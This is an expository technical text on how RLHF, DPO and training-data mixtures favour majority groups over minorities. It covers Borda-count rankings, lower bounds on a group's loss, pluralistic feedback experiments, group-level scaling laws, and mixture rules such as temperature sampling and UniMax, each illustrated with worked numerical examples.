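With β = 0.1, a 60% majority in the data is enough that a model trained to the optimum almost never gives the other group's answer. Training usually stops before the optimum, so a real model may give that answer more often.

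The starting model matters more when β is large. If the starting model favours B by 9 to 1, an 80% majority for A moves the odds of A against B only to 4 to 9 with β = 1, so the trained model still answers B 69% of the time. With β = 0.1, the trained model favours A by more than 100,000 to 1.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that standard RLHF and DPO can amplify majority preferences by several orders of magnitude, and traces the problem to the KL penalty. The penalty favours both answers that were likely under the starting model and variety (entropy). A developer who lowers β, the penalty's weight, to let the model move further from its starting point also weakens the incentive for varied answers.

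The proposed remedy gives the two parts separate weights, a for variety and b for staying close to the starting model. The best M is then proportional to M_ref^(b/a) · exp(r/a). With a = 1, the odds in the example stay at 4 to 1 however small b is.

With no penalty, a model that maximises the reward gives the majority's answer every time, even if the majority is only 51%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) proposes "preference matching", in which the model gives answers in the proportions that the reward model implies. The proposal is meant only for prompts without a single correct answer. If 20% of raters believe something false, few developers would want the model to repeat it 20% of the time.

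Even for matters of taste, matching the groups' proportions satisfies fewer requests than always giving the larger group's answer. If the two groups send prompts in the same 80:20 proportions, a model that always answers A satisfies 80% of requests, while a model that answers A 80% of the time satisfies 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Matching helps the smaller group, but its members still get the answer they don't want 80% of the time.

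### More than two answers

With three or more answers, one reward function often can't reproduce the average preference for every pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. Suppose half the raters choose A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, while the other half are indifferent among all three. On average, A beats B and B beats C 70% of the time each. A single Bradley-Terry model that matched those two rates would have A beat C 84% of the time, but the true average is 74%. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives a general proof that a mixture of Bradley-Terry models is not always a Bradley-Terry model.

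Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that the pooled reward ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a random rater prefers it to an answer drawn at random from those in the comparison data.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. When the loss is at its minimum, every answer y satisfies

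average of σ( r(y) − r(z) ) over the alternatives z = Borda score of y

The left side rises with r(y), so an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can score every answer independently. Real reward models share parameters between answers, and Halpern and colleagues describe cases where such a model ranks one answer above another even though every rater prefers the second.

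Borda counting favours answers that many people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. This can protect a minority, but not against a united majority. Suppose 80% of raters rank A first, a compromise C second and B third, and the other 20% rank them in the opposite order. If each pair is compared equally often, A wins 80% of its comparisons, C wins 50% and B wins 20%.

A compromise can also win when most people prefer something else. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average reward but narrowly get the highest Borda score, beating each of the others 50.3% of the time.

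The ranking also depends on which answers are in the data. Suppose 55% of raters prefer A to B. With only these two answers, A has the higher reward. Now add a paraphrase of B that everyone finds slightly worse than B. A still wins 55% of its comparisons, but B wins 45% against A and 100% against the paraphrase, an average of 72.5%. B now has the highest reward, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Halpern and colleagues point out that near-duplicates are especially common in text from language models. One remedy is to give less weight to answers that have many close neighbours, but the developer must decide what counts as close.

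Shirali and colleagues looked for this sensitivity in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They treated the response options as answers and estimated each group's rewards from people's responses. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136. For half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the sampling between options was enough to alter the ranking. The data are survey responses rather than judgements of chatbot answers, but the results show that the problem doesn't require unusual preferences.

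Some methods avoid fitting a reward. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a model whose answers people prefer to any other model's at least half the time. This handles cases in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. But it doesn't help an outvoted group. In the 80:20 example, a model that always answers A meets the condition, and it is the only one that does if there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

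### A lower bound on a group's loss

Chakraborty and colleagues also derived a lower bound on how much a group loses when a developer uses a pooled reward. The baseline is a model tuned on the group's own reward. They score both models by that reward, minus the usual KL penalty, and call the difference the alignment gap. Their theorem has the form

alignment gap ≥ C · ε · (1 − s) / β²

Here s is the group's share of the feedback, and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. C combines constants that depend on the reward model's features and on the smallest probability the language model gives to any answer.

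With two groups and one pair of answers, ε is the difference between the groups' probabilities of preferring A. If 80% of raters choose A 95% of the time and the other 20% choose it 5% of the time, ε is 0.9. The factor ε·(1 − s) is then 0.72 for the smaller group and 0.18 for the larger one.

The last step of the proof uses the square of the distance between the pooled reward and the group's reward, but inserts the bound on that distance without squaring it. Correcting this mistake changes the two factors to 0.52 and 0.03. The bound still grows with distinctiveness and with 1 − s, but it is weaker than stated.

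The theorem assumes unlimited data and a reward that is a weighted sum of fixed features. It also requires ε to be positive, which is a serious restriction when there are more than two groups. In that case, ε is the group's distance from some reference group minus the largest distance of any other group from the same reference. Splitting the 20% minority into two groups of 10% with identical views makes ε zero, because both are equally far from the majority. The lower bound on each group's loss is then zero even though the model and its answers haven't changed, so a bound of zero is not evidence that a group is unharmed.

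The result also changes if the prompt reveals the group, because s is the group's share of the feedback on the answers in question. If only Swahili speakers judge answers to Swahili prompts, s is 1 for those prompts and the bound disappears. This requires the reward model to have features that distinguish Swahili from other languages, and the judgements to come from Swahili speakers. If a reward model trained on English preferences scores answers to prompts translated into Swahili, Swahili speakers contribute none of the feedback, even though the prompts are in their language.

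Chakraborty and colleagues call their theorem an impossibility result for RLHF with a single reward. But in the 80:20 example, a different training method could only change which group bears the loss.

Their first experiment shows an avoidable loss. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, on preferences about film reviews, with 80% of the data favouring positive reviews and 20% favouring short ones. With a pooled reward, the model wrote positive reviews that were too long for the second group. The majority had little reason to oppose short reviews, since a review can be both positive and short. The researchers' own method, which trains for the worst-off group, produced reviews that were both.

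The second experiment is closer to a real disagreement. GPT-4 simulated two groups of raters, one preferring answers an elementary-school student could understand and the other preferring answers only a PhD student in the field could understand. When the groups contributed equal shares of the data, the pooled reward model predicted the second group's choices 70.4% of the time. This fell to 48.8% when the first group was twice as large and 42.0% when it was ten times as large, which is worse than guessing.

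If both groups judged the same test pairs, even these groups must have agreed on more than a third of them. If they had disagreed about every pair, every correct prediction for one group would have been wrong for the other, and the two accuracies would have added up to 100%. With equal shares, they added up to 137%.

### What should a single model maximise?

If one model has to serve everyone, a developer might aim for the highest average reward across users or the highest reward for the worst-off group. Shirali and colleagues argue that comparisons between answers can support only the first kind of goal. A comparison reveals the difference between two rewards, so adding 5 to all of one group's rewards changes none of its choices. A rule for combining the groups' rewards should therefore rank answers the same way no matter what constant is added to each group's rewards. They prove that, under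 weak conditions, only affine rules do this, meaning weighted sums of the groups' rewards plus a constant.

The table shows what goes wrong with other rules. Its last two rows add 5 to group 2's rewards.

| Answer | Group 1's reward | Group 2's reward | Lower of the two | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Y | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X, after adding 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Y, after adding 5 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 3.5 |

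A developer who maximises the lower reward would choose Y before the change and X after it, even though group 2's preferences have not changed. Maximising the average gives X both times. The result also rules out multiplying the groups' rewards together, another common way of favouring balanced outcomes.

The proof covers only rules that score an answer from the groups' rewards for that answer alone, so it does not apply to Borda counting, which also uses the rewards for the alternatives. A developer could also measure each group's gain relative to its average reward for the starting model's answers, then maximise the smallest gain. Adding a constant to a group's rewards would then not change the result. But the choice of baseline affects which group counts as worst off, so the developer would have to justify it.

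Averaging also assumes that people who choose more consistently feel more strongly, because the Bradley-Terry model estimates strength of preference from consistency of choice. If a group picks one answer over another 99% of the time, the reward gap is ln 99, or about 4.6, while at 73% it is about 1. But people can agree almost unanimously about something trivial, such as a spelling mistake, and be divided over something they care about deeply. The affine result also doesn't determine the weights. Shirali and colleagues treat equal weights for all users as the natural choice, but accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

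Standard training doesn't maximise the average reward. In one of their examples, 90% of users slightly prefer answer Y, giving it a reward of 1 against 0.5 for X. The other 10% find Y offensive and give it −10, against 0.5 for X. X has the higher average reward, at 0.5 against −0.1 for Y. But 56% of judgements favour Y, because the 10% can do no more than vote against it every time, so the pooled reward ranks Y higher. If the starting model gave X and Y equally often, the tuned model would give Y about 92% of the time with β = 0.1.

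More data of the same kind can't correct this. Shirali and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons. One of their arguments multiplies everyone's rewards in any population by, say, 100, then adds enough completely indifferent people to make the original members 1% of the total. The average reward is unchanged, but 99% of the judgements are now random. Populations with opposite average preferences can therefore produce almost identical data.

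If a developer knows which judgements came from the same person, they can use pairs of judgements from each rater to estimate how much people differ and partly correct the DPO loss. A full correction is possible if someone from every group judges every pair of responses. The probability that all the groups choose response A, divided by the probability that they all choose response B, equals the exponential of the sum of their reward gaps. The developer can therefore recover the average reward by training only on response pairs where everyone agrees.

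Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of user, no loss of the same general form as DPO's can recover the average reward without discarding the pairs on which the types disagree, which removes much of the data when disagreement is common. They tested DPO on unanimous judgements using Llama-3-8B and three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. It ranked 71.7% of test pairs in line with the average reward, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. To get unanimous judgements, they resampled the simulated users' choices until all three agreed. With real raters, most of that effort would be wasted. As a more practical alternative, they suggest fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results.

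### Feedback from real groups

The examples so far involve invented or simulated groups, but *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collected feedback from 1,095 people in the US and Germany. Each person rated five answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, giving 27,375 ratings. A chatbot without safety filters wrote the answers, sometimes after being told, for example, to answer as someone who believes in patriarchy.

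The groups' ratings differed on average. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. Black raters had 44% higher odds than White raters of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals.

Members of the same group also disagreed a great deal, so dividing raters by gender, ethnicity or politics leaves much of the disagreement inside the groups. Agreement about toxicity within each of these groups was only 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

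Ali and colleagues then used DPO to tune separate copies of seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on feedback from different groups. Within each comparison, both groups supplied the same number of ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the tuned models' answers.

| Feedback compared | Quality scored | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal rather than conservative | Emotional awareness | 5.0 points higher |
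| White rather than Black | Emotional awareness | 4.7 points higher |
| Female rather than male | Toxicity | 3.4 points lower |

The choice of group therefore measurably affects the model. But the experiment doesn't show that one group's data harms another group. Testing for that harm would require training a model on both groups' feedback and having each group judge whether it was better or worse than the model trained on that group's feedback alone.

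The scores also don't show which model serves a group better. Black and conservative raters saw more emotional awareness in the same answers, so they may define it differently. A model tuned on their feedback could score lower with GPT-4o-mini and still suit them better. The researchers checked the scorer against two human experts on 50 answers and found 85% agreement, but this is weak evidence that its scores reflect each group's views.

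### Keeping disagreement in the data

Developers often reduce several ratings of an answer to one label before training. Many prominent systems do this by majority vote, according to Halpern and colleagues. This increases the majority's share of the labels before tuning begins. If 80% of people prefer A, a majority of three randomly chosen raters will prefer A 89.6% of the time. The reward gap rises from ln 4 to about ln 8.6, and with β = 0.1, the tuned model's odds for A rise from a million to 1 to more than two billion to 1. With larger panels, the minority's preference almost disappears from the labels.

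Ali and colleagues compared five ways of handling disagreement about toxicity. The table shows how much each changed the models' toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with no tuning.

| Training labels | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All individual ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating, rounded | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rating chosen at random | −0.146 |
| Only answers with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

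Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than majority vote did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information, but the training sets also differed in size. There were about three ratings per answer, so keeping them all gave roughly three times as many labels as a majority vote. The unanimous set was even smaller, because raters disagreed about roughly 85% of answers, and its size could explain much of its poor result.

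Averaging is a fairer comparison, since it also produces one label per answer, and it reduced toxicity 45% more than majority vote. But the majority vote was weak because, with about three raters and a five-point scale, often no rating had a majority, and the researchers broke ties at random. The "majority" label was therefore often just one person's rating, which may be why it did little better than a random choice. A vote among many raters, or on a choice between two answers, might do better.

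Lower toxicity also doesn't mean that the model serves every group. Women and men disagreed about how toxic the answers were, and the experiment did not measure how satisfied either group was with the result. Training on every rating keeps a minority's judgements in the data, but DPO still fits one pooled preference to all the ratings. In the 80:20 example, the odds reach a million to 1 when the preferences are pooled this way.

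## How a group's share of the data changes its results

In the 80:20 example, the groups' shares matter because the groups want different answers. Shares also matter when everyone agrees on the right answer, because a model learns little about a group that supplies few examples. Rolf and colleagues describe this with a formula for a model's average loss on group g:

loss_g = σ_g²·n_g^(−p) + τ_g²·n^(−q) + δ_g

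Here n_g is the number of training examples from group g, and n is the total across all groups. The first term is the part of the loss that only group g's own data can reduce. The second term shrinks as any group adds data. The last term, δ_g, would remain even with unlimited data. The constants σ_g and τ_g set the size of the first two terms (σ no longer denotes the logistic function), and p and q set how quickly those terms shrink.

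A linear model shows where the two data terms come from. Suppose it has d coefficients shared by both groups and a constant offset that differs between them. If n_g of the n examples come from a group, the squared error on that group, apart from unavoidable noise, is proportional to about 1/n_g + d/n. The first term comes from estimating the offset, which only the group's own examples help with, and the second from estimating the coefficients, which all the examples help with. With 100 coefficients and 10,000 examples, 100 of them from the group, the two terms are about equal.

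If group B adds data and group A's data stays the same, n rises and A's predicted loss falls or does not change. The formula therefore allows positive transfer but not negative interference. A's predicted loss can rise only if the total is fixed and B's examples replace some of A's.

Rolf and colleagues found a counterexample in one of their own datasets, a collection of skin-lesion images from several studies. The largest study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all 7,401 were benign. Leaving that study out raised the model's score on images from the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905. The score is the probability that the model rates a random malignant image as more suspicious than a random benign one. The scaling law that Longpre and colleagues fitted for languages can describe this kind of harm, because its size term grows as languages are added.

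### Why the average favours a minority

Suppose a developer can collect n examples and wants the lowest average loss across the population. Let γ_g be group g's share of the population and α_g its share of the data. The second and third terms of the formula don't depend on how the developer divides the n examples, so only the first matters. The task is to minimise the sum over groups of

γ_g·σ_g²·α_g^(−p)

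At the best allocation, moving a few examples from one group to another can't lower this sum, so an extra example must be worth the same in every group. This means that γ_g·σ_g²·α_g^(−(p+1)) is equal for all groups, which gives

α_g proportional to (γ_g·σ_g²)^(1/(p+1))

With p = 1, the exponent is ½. If a minority makes up 10% of the population and both groups are equally hard to learn, the shares are proportional to √0.1 ≈ 0.316 and √0.9 ≈ 0.949, so the minority should supply 25% of the data. If the minority's σ² is four times the majority's, the minority's value rises to √(4 × 0.1) ≈ 0.632 and its share to 40%.

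The table shows the first term of the formula for the case where the groups are equally hard to learn, in multiples of σ²/n.

| Minority's share of the data | Minority's loss | Majority's loss | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50.0 | 1.02 | 5.92 |
| 10% | 10.0 | 1.11 | 2.00 |
| 25% | 4.0 | 1.33 | 1.60 |
| 40% | 2.5 | 1.67 | 1.75 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Even a developer who cares only about the average loss should over-represent the minority, because each extra example from a group lowers that group's loss by less than the one before. When the minority supplies 10% of the data, one more minority example lowers the minority's loss 81 times as much as one more majority example lowers the majority's. The minority counts for a ninth as much in the average, so its extra example still lowers the average loss nine times as much.

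The minority's best share of the data depends on p. It falls from 25% to about 19% when p = 0.5, and to about 14% when p = 0.2. As p approaches zero, the best allocation for equally hard groups approaches their population shares. Most of the exponents that Rolf and colleagues later estimated were well below 1, so the 25% in the example is on the high side.

A minority group should supply less than its population share of the data if it is sufficiently easier to learn than the majority. With p = 1, for example, this applies to a group that makes up 10% of the population if its σ² is less than a ninth of the majority's. But if all groups are equally hard to learn, every group with a below-average share of the population should supply at least that share of the data. With two groups, the smaller one should supply more than half of the data only if it is harder to learn.

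A large σ² is not always a reason to collect more data. Rolf and colleagues warn that a group may need many examples because the model or its features were designed around the majority, and a better model may then be the right remedy. If annotators systematically mislabel a group's examples, collecting more examples labeled the same way won't help.

### What happened on five datasets

Rolf and colleagues tested how a group's share of the training data affects results on five prediction tasks, each with two groups. For every task, they fixed the total number of training examples, varied one group's share from 0% to 100%, and repeated the experiment ten times.

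| Task | Groups |
|---|---|
| Does the thing in the picture travel by air or land? | Animals, vehicles |
| Is a skin lesion malignant? | Patients aged 55 or over, younger patients |
| How many stars did a book reviewer give? | History, fantasy |
| Did a student earn an online course certificate? | At most secondary education, more than secondary |
| Does a person earn over $50,000? | Women, men |

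The average loss changed little over a wide middle range of shares, though each group's loss could change considerably. For the pictures, the average rose sharply only when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training data. For the skin lesions, it rose when older patients supplied less than 20% of the data.

The invented numbers in the earlier table show the same pattern. Raising the minority's share from 25% to 40% changes the average by only 9% but cuts the minority's loss by more than a third. A developer can therefore often help a small group much more with little harm to the average.

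Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, found a similarly broad range of good mixtures with four groups. Each group combines a label with another attribute. For example, the four groups can be waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on water and landbirds on land. They trained models on 343 mixtures for each of four datasets and tested them on equal numbers of examples from each group. Many unbalanced mixtures did as well as the balanced one or better.

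Pan and colleagues also derived a way to estimate which change in the mixture would raise accuracy fastest. From three starting mixtures, following this estimate improved accuracy faster than moving straight towards equal shares. They chose these mixtures because their theory predicted a large difference, so the typical advantage is probably smaller.

A developer who can't collect new data usually changes the mixture weights instead. Rolf and colleagues prove that this is an imperfect substitute. For a fixed model, the estimate of a weighted average of the groups' losses has the lowest variance when each group's share of the examples is proportional to its target weight times the standard deviation of its loss. Suppose a group with a target weight of 10% supplies only 2% of the data, and the developer corrects for this with weights. If losses vary equally within that group and within the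 rest of the data, the variance of the estimate is about a third higher than if the group had supplied 10%.

In the experiments, reweighting helped most when one group had hardly any data. It helped less when the data was well allocated across groups, and a good allocation improved accuracy more than reweighting a bad one. Weighting examples by population share had little effect on the course certificates and incomes, where the models were random forests, and it increased the loss on the book reviews. On the two image tasks, group DRO, which trains for the group with the highest loss, reduced group losses more than weighting by population share did.

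### Exponents that don't hold still

To fit the formula, Rolf and colleagues varied both the total amount of data and each group's share. They let p and q differ between groups and limited both to values from 0 to 2.

| Task | Group | p (own data) | q (all data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | Animals | 0.47 | 2.0 |
| Pictures | Vehicles | 0.54 | 2.0 |
| Skin lesions | Aged 55 or over | 0.20 | 1.9 |
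| Skin lesions | Under 55 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Book reviews | History | 0.074 | 0.37 |
| Book reviews | Fantasy | 0.020 | 0.39 |
| Course certificates | At most secondary education | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Course certificates | More than secondary | 0.068 | 0.61 |
| Income | Women | 0.018 | 0.59 |
| Income | Men | 0.21 | 0.50 |

The formula for the best allocation assumes that all groups have the same p, but women's and men's exponents on the income task differ by a factor of more than ten. For both groups of pictures, the fitted exponent of the second term also means very little, because the fit put τ at almost zero and the term nearly vanishes.

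For fantasy reviews, p = 0.020, so doubling their number shrinks the first term by only 1.4%, which makes the term almost impossible to distinguish from a constant. As a result, the fitted irreducible loss was zero for fantasy, with a standard deviation of 0.72, compared with 0.41 for history. The zero does not mean that enough data could make the fantasy predictions perfect. Rolf and colleagues caution against reading the parameters literally, since quite different values can fit the same results.

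The instability matters when someone uses the fitted curves to plan a dataset. In a simulation with the book reviews, Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews per genre and calculated the shares that would minimise the higher of the two genres' losses. On average, these shares made that loss lower than equal or population shares did, without raising the average loss. But across ten pilot samples, the recommended share for one genre ranged from 0.02% to 4% for a new dataset of 5,000 reviews, and from 0.002% to 82% for one of 40,000. A developer with only one pilot sample could not have known how much the recommendation depended on it.

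### When balance makes no difference

For some groups, the first term of the formula may be close to zero, which would make examples from any group as useful as their own. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to identify these groups before collecting data. They trained models to make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a comment is toxic, on chest X-rays, skin lesions, online comments and handwritten digits. They first trained a model on a random sample, then fine-tuned it on 11 mixtures for each attribute, varying one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points while holding the total constant.

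They then fitted a straight line to each group's accuracy against its share of the data. The slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14, where 0.14 means accuracy is about 14 percentage points higher when all the fine-tuning data comes from the group than when none does. The table gives some of the results, averaged over the two groups in each split.

| Data | Groups | Slope, whole model tuned | Slope, last layer tuned |
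|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Source of the image | 0.129 | 0.020 |
| Comments | Sexual orientation mentioned or not | 0.094 | 0.000 |
| Skin lesions | Location on the body | 0.082 | 0.010 |
| Skin lesions | Male, female | 0.058 | 0.004 |
| Chest X-rays | Frontal or side view | 0.034 | 0.001 |
| Chest X-rays | Male, female | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Chest X-rays | White, non-white | −0.003 | −0.002 |
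| Skin lesions | Random split | −0.010 | −0.001 |

The random split shows that a slope of about 0.01 can arise by chance, so the share of women or non-white patients made no detectable difference on the chest X-rays. The share of women did matter on the skin lesions. Whether a demographic group needs its own data therefore depends on the task as well as the group.

A straight-line fit also misses some of the effect, because the loss changed about twice as steeply when a group's share was below 10% or above 90%. This is expected if the first few examples from a group are the most useful. Alloula and colleagues also tried Rolf and colleagues' formula, but it was even less stable on their data. For the two sexes in the chest X-ray data, the estimate of σ was 0 for one and 278 for the other, with a standard deviation of 647.

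The proposed explanation is the latent separation hypothesis. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, which the last layer uses to make the judgement. If the starting model represents two groups similarly, what it learns from one should also apply to the other; otherwise, each group needs its own examples.

One experiment illustrates this with a model that decides whether a digit is odd or even. The digits are red or green, but their colour doesn't affect the answer. The model represented red and green digits alike, and changing the share of each colour hardly affected accuracy. But it represented digits below 5 differently from higher ones, and had to learn to classify each set separately. Accuracy on either set dropped sharply when that set was missing from the fine-tuning data.

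### A bound and its limits

The measure of separation is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Alloula and colleagues compare the groups' representations separately for each correct answer, so toxic comments that mention religion, for example, are compared with toxic comments that don't. If the distance is at most ε in both comparisons, then switching from one fine-tuning mixture to another satisfies

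change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

The proof fixes the representation and lets only the last layer change. Any last layer divides the possible representations into a "yes" region and a "no" region. Since the groups' distributions differ by at most ε, a classifier's accuracy on one group can differ from its overall accuracy by at most ε. Comparing two classifiers allows this difference twice, plus whatever change there was overall. (Accuracy here is the average of the accuracies on "yes" and "no" cases.)

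The bound is loose. With ε = 0.05 and no overall change, it allows a group's accuracy to move by 10 percentage points, while the largest last-layer slope in the table is only 0.02. A large ε permits a large change but doesn't require one. Alloula and colleagues estimate the distance separately for each number in the representation and average the results. The distance between the full distributions is at least as large as the largest of these distances, so their average can be too low to guarantee the bound.

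The stronger evidence is the correlation between separation and sensitivity to a group's share, which ranged from 0.33 to 0.93 when the researchers tuned the whole model or trained it from scratch. It ranged from 0.60 to 0.95 for two large medical-image models with a new last layer, and was 0.78 when they tuned one of these models with LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters. Individual correlations are imprecise because each dataset has at most 11 attributes, and the skin-lesion dataset has only five. In the two models with a new last layer, balancing the data by type of X-ray procedure or view raised average group accuracy by about 3 percentage points, while balancing it by sex or race did little.

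Alloula and colleagues also tested three better-known explanations: that a group benefits from extra data if it was rare in the first round of training, if the model started out worse on it, or if its examples are unevenly divided between "yes" and "no". They reject all three because none works consistently across the datasets. On the comments, though, the second and third factors correlated with the change in loss at 0.93 and −0.95, both in the expected direction. The comments are the only text dataset in the study, so these explanations may still be useful for language.

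The researchers tested whether separation causes sensitivity by training a chest X-ray model with a penalty for representing frontal and side views differently. Across five attributes, the average distance fell from 0.995 to 0.87, and the average accuracy slope fell from 0.010 to zero. Overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%. The result fits the hypothesis, but a model that has lost this much accuracy may respond less to its training data for reasons other than reduced separation. The bound doesn't explain the result, because at distances this large it permits a change of any size.

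Another experiment, in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026), supports the same conclusion. A model that represented two groups of data jointly scored 0.40 on generalising from one group to the other, compared with 0.09 for a model that represented them separately.

Measuring separation takes much less compute than training a model on every mixture, and it can show a developer where balancing is most likely to help. It could also become an excuse for not collecting data from marginalised groups, as Alloula and colleagues acknowledge. Even if the share of non-white patients is found not to matter, the share of a particular ethnic group within that category might.

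### From classifiers to preference data

The models in these experiments on allocation either classify inputs or predict ratings. They choose from a short list of answers, and in most cases the correct answer doesn't depend on who is asking. Alloula and colleagues leave the study of language models' data mixtures to future work.

Disagreement between groups changes the argument for over-representing a minority in preference data. Under Rolf and colleagues' formula, a group's loss falls to δ_g as the dataset grows, whatever the group's share. With a pooled reward model, each group's loss still depends on its share when the groups disagree, however many judgements the developer collects. In the 80:20 example, where the groups always prefer opposite answers, the loss approaches −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22 for the larger group and −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61 for the smaller one. With equal shares, it approaches 0.69 for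 both.

If the groups also make up 80% and 20% of the population, the average loss is lowest when the data has those proportions. Over-representing the minority still helps its members but now raises the average loss, so a developer who does it has to justify it on grounds of fairness. Most real preference data probably combines both situations, since groups agree about some answers and disagree about others.

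Chakraborty and colleagues varied how much of the data came from each of two simulated groups with opposed tastes. In one experiment, GPT-4 compared the tuned model's answers with the original model's according to each group's preferences. With equal shares, the tuned model won 52.6% of the time for the second group. That win rate fell to 48.9% when the first group's share was twice as large, 46.7% at six times and 45.0% at ten times, while the first group's win rate stayed between 55% and 59%. The test had only 50 prompts, so the steady decline is more informative than any single figure.

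Reducing a group's share also reduced the amount of data it had, which may explain part of the decline. But a lack of data should only push accuracy towards 50%, and the reward model did worse than guessing for the smaller group, so it must have learned the other group's preferences.

Having little data matters more when each group has its own reward model. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated Chakraborty and colleagues' film-review experiment with separate reward models and varied the minority's share of the data. The minority had to supply about 20% before its results came close to the majority's. The error bound for a separate reward model depends on the number of judgements from that group, like the first term in Rolf and colleagues' formula. When the reward models share a layer that learns features common to all groups, the bound depends on the size of the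 whole dataset, like the second term.

A proper test on preference data would need several series of training runs, each repeated with different random seeds:

- One series would hold the total number of pairs constant and vary a group's share from 0% to 100%, as Alloula and colleagues did.
- Another would keep the group's own pairs and add the other group's, which would reveal negative interference that a fixed total can hide.
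- A third would use the same added prompts and answers but replace the other group's judgements with the first group's. The difference between this series and the second would show how much of the effect comes from disagreement.

Each group would have to judge the results, using prompts that were not in the training data.

The developer could check the latent separation hypothesis in the same test. A reward model that predicts which of two answers a person chose is a binary classifier, so the 2ε bound applies to it if its representation is fixed. But the developer would have to compare the groups' representations separately for each choice, using judgements from both groups. Two groups can send identical prompts and see identical answers, so comparing only the text would show no separation even if they disagreed about every pair.

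Ali and colleagues have some of the data for such a test, because people from all their groups rated answers from the same set. Their existing models give only the two ends of the curve. Filling in the rest would take a lot of data, because keeping the total constant requires each group to be able to supply the whole training set by itself. The study has only 5,475 ratings for each quality.

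## Rules and forecasts for setting the mixture

Developers usually set the mixture weights before the main training run, because few can train a model on every possible mixture and keep the best one. They use either a rule based only on the size of each group's dataset or a forecast from small trial runs.

### Rules that need only dataset sizes

The usual rule is temperature sampling. If a group supplies a share p of the collected data, its mixture weight is proportional to p^(1/τ), where the developer chooses the temperature τ. With τ = 1, the weights equal the dataset shares, and as τ grows, they get closer to equal.

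Suppose groups A, B and C supply 900,000, 90,000 and 10,000 examples, or 90%, 9% and 1% of the total. Raising these shares to the power 1/3.3 gives 0.969, 0.482 and 0.248, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of about 57%, 28% and 15%. If the model trains on a million examples, about 146,000 come from C, so each of C's examples appears almost 15 times, while more than a third of A's examples go unused.

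| Rule | A | B | C | Passes over C's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset shares (τ = 1) | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1 |
| Temperature sampling, τ = 1.43 | 80% | 16% | 3.5% | 3.5 |
| Temperature sampling, τ = 3.3 | 57% | 28% | 15% | 14.6 |
| UniMax, at most 4 passes | 60% | 36% | 4% | 4 |
| Equal shares | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33 |

*UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023) lists temperatures from 1.43 to 3.33 for five multilingual models, and Foroutan and colleagues used 3.3. These temperatures can cause extreme repetition. The web corpus mC4 has about 92,000 times as much English as Yoruba, and a model that trains on a trillion of its tokens at a temperature of 3.33 sees the text of the smallest languages more than 100 times.

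Rolf and colleagues' formula for the best allocation partially justifies temperature sampling. If all groups are equally hard to learn, the shares that minimise the population's average loss are proportional to each group's population share raised to a power, as in temperature sampling. Most of the exponents they estimated correspond to a τ between 1 and 2, so a τ of 3.3 favours small groups more than minimising the average loss would justify. But temperature sampling starts from shares of the dataset, not shares of the population. It treats a group with 20% of the users and 2% of the data as a 2% group, which means giving people more weight because more of their text is available.

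UniMax, a rule proposed by Chung and colleagues, directly limits repetition. The developer sets a total budget and a maximum number of passes over any language's text. The rule allocates the budget one language at a time, starting with the language that has the least text. At each step, it divides the remaining budget equally among the languages without an allocation. If a language has too little text to fill its equal share within the limit, it gets the maximum number of passes, and the rest of its share is left for the other languages.

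In the example with a budget of a million examples and a limit of four passes, C's equal share would be 333,333, but it can supply only 40,000. That leaves 960,000 for A and B. B's half would be 480,000, but it can supply only 360,000, so A gets the remaining 600,000. Unlike with temperature sampling, the shares depend on the budget. With 100,000 examples, each group gets a third, because C can supply 33,333 in under four passes. With two million, the shares are 80% for A, 18% for B and 2% for C.

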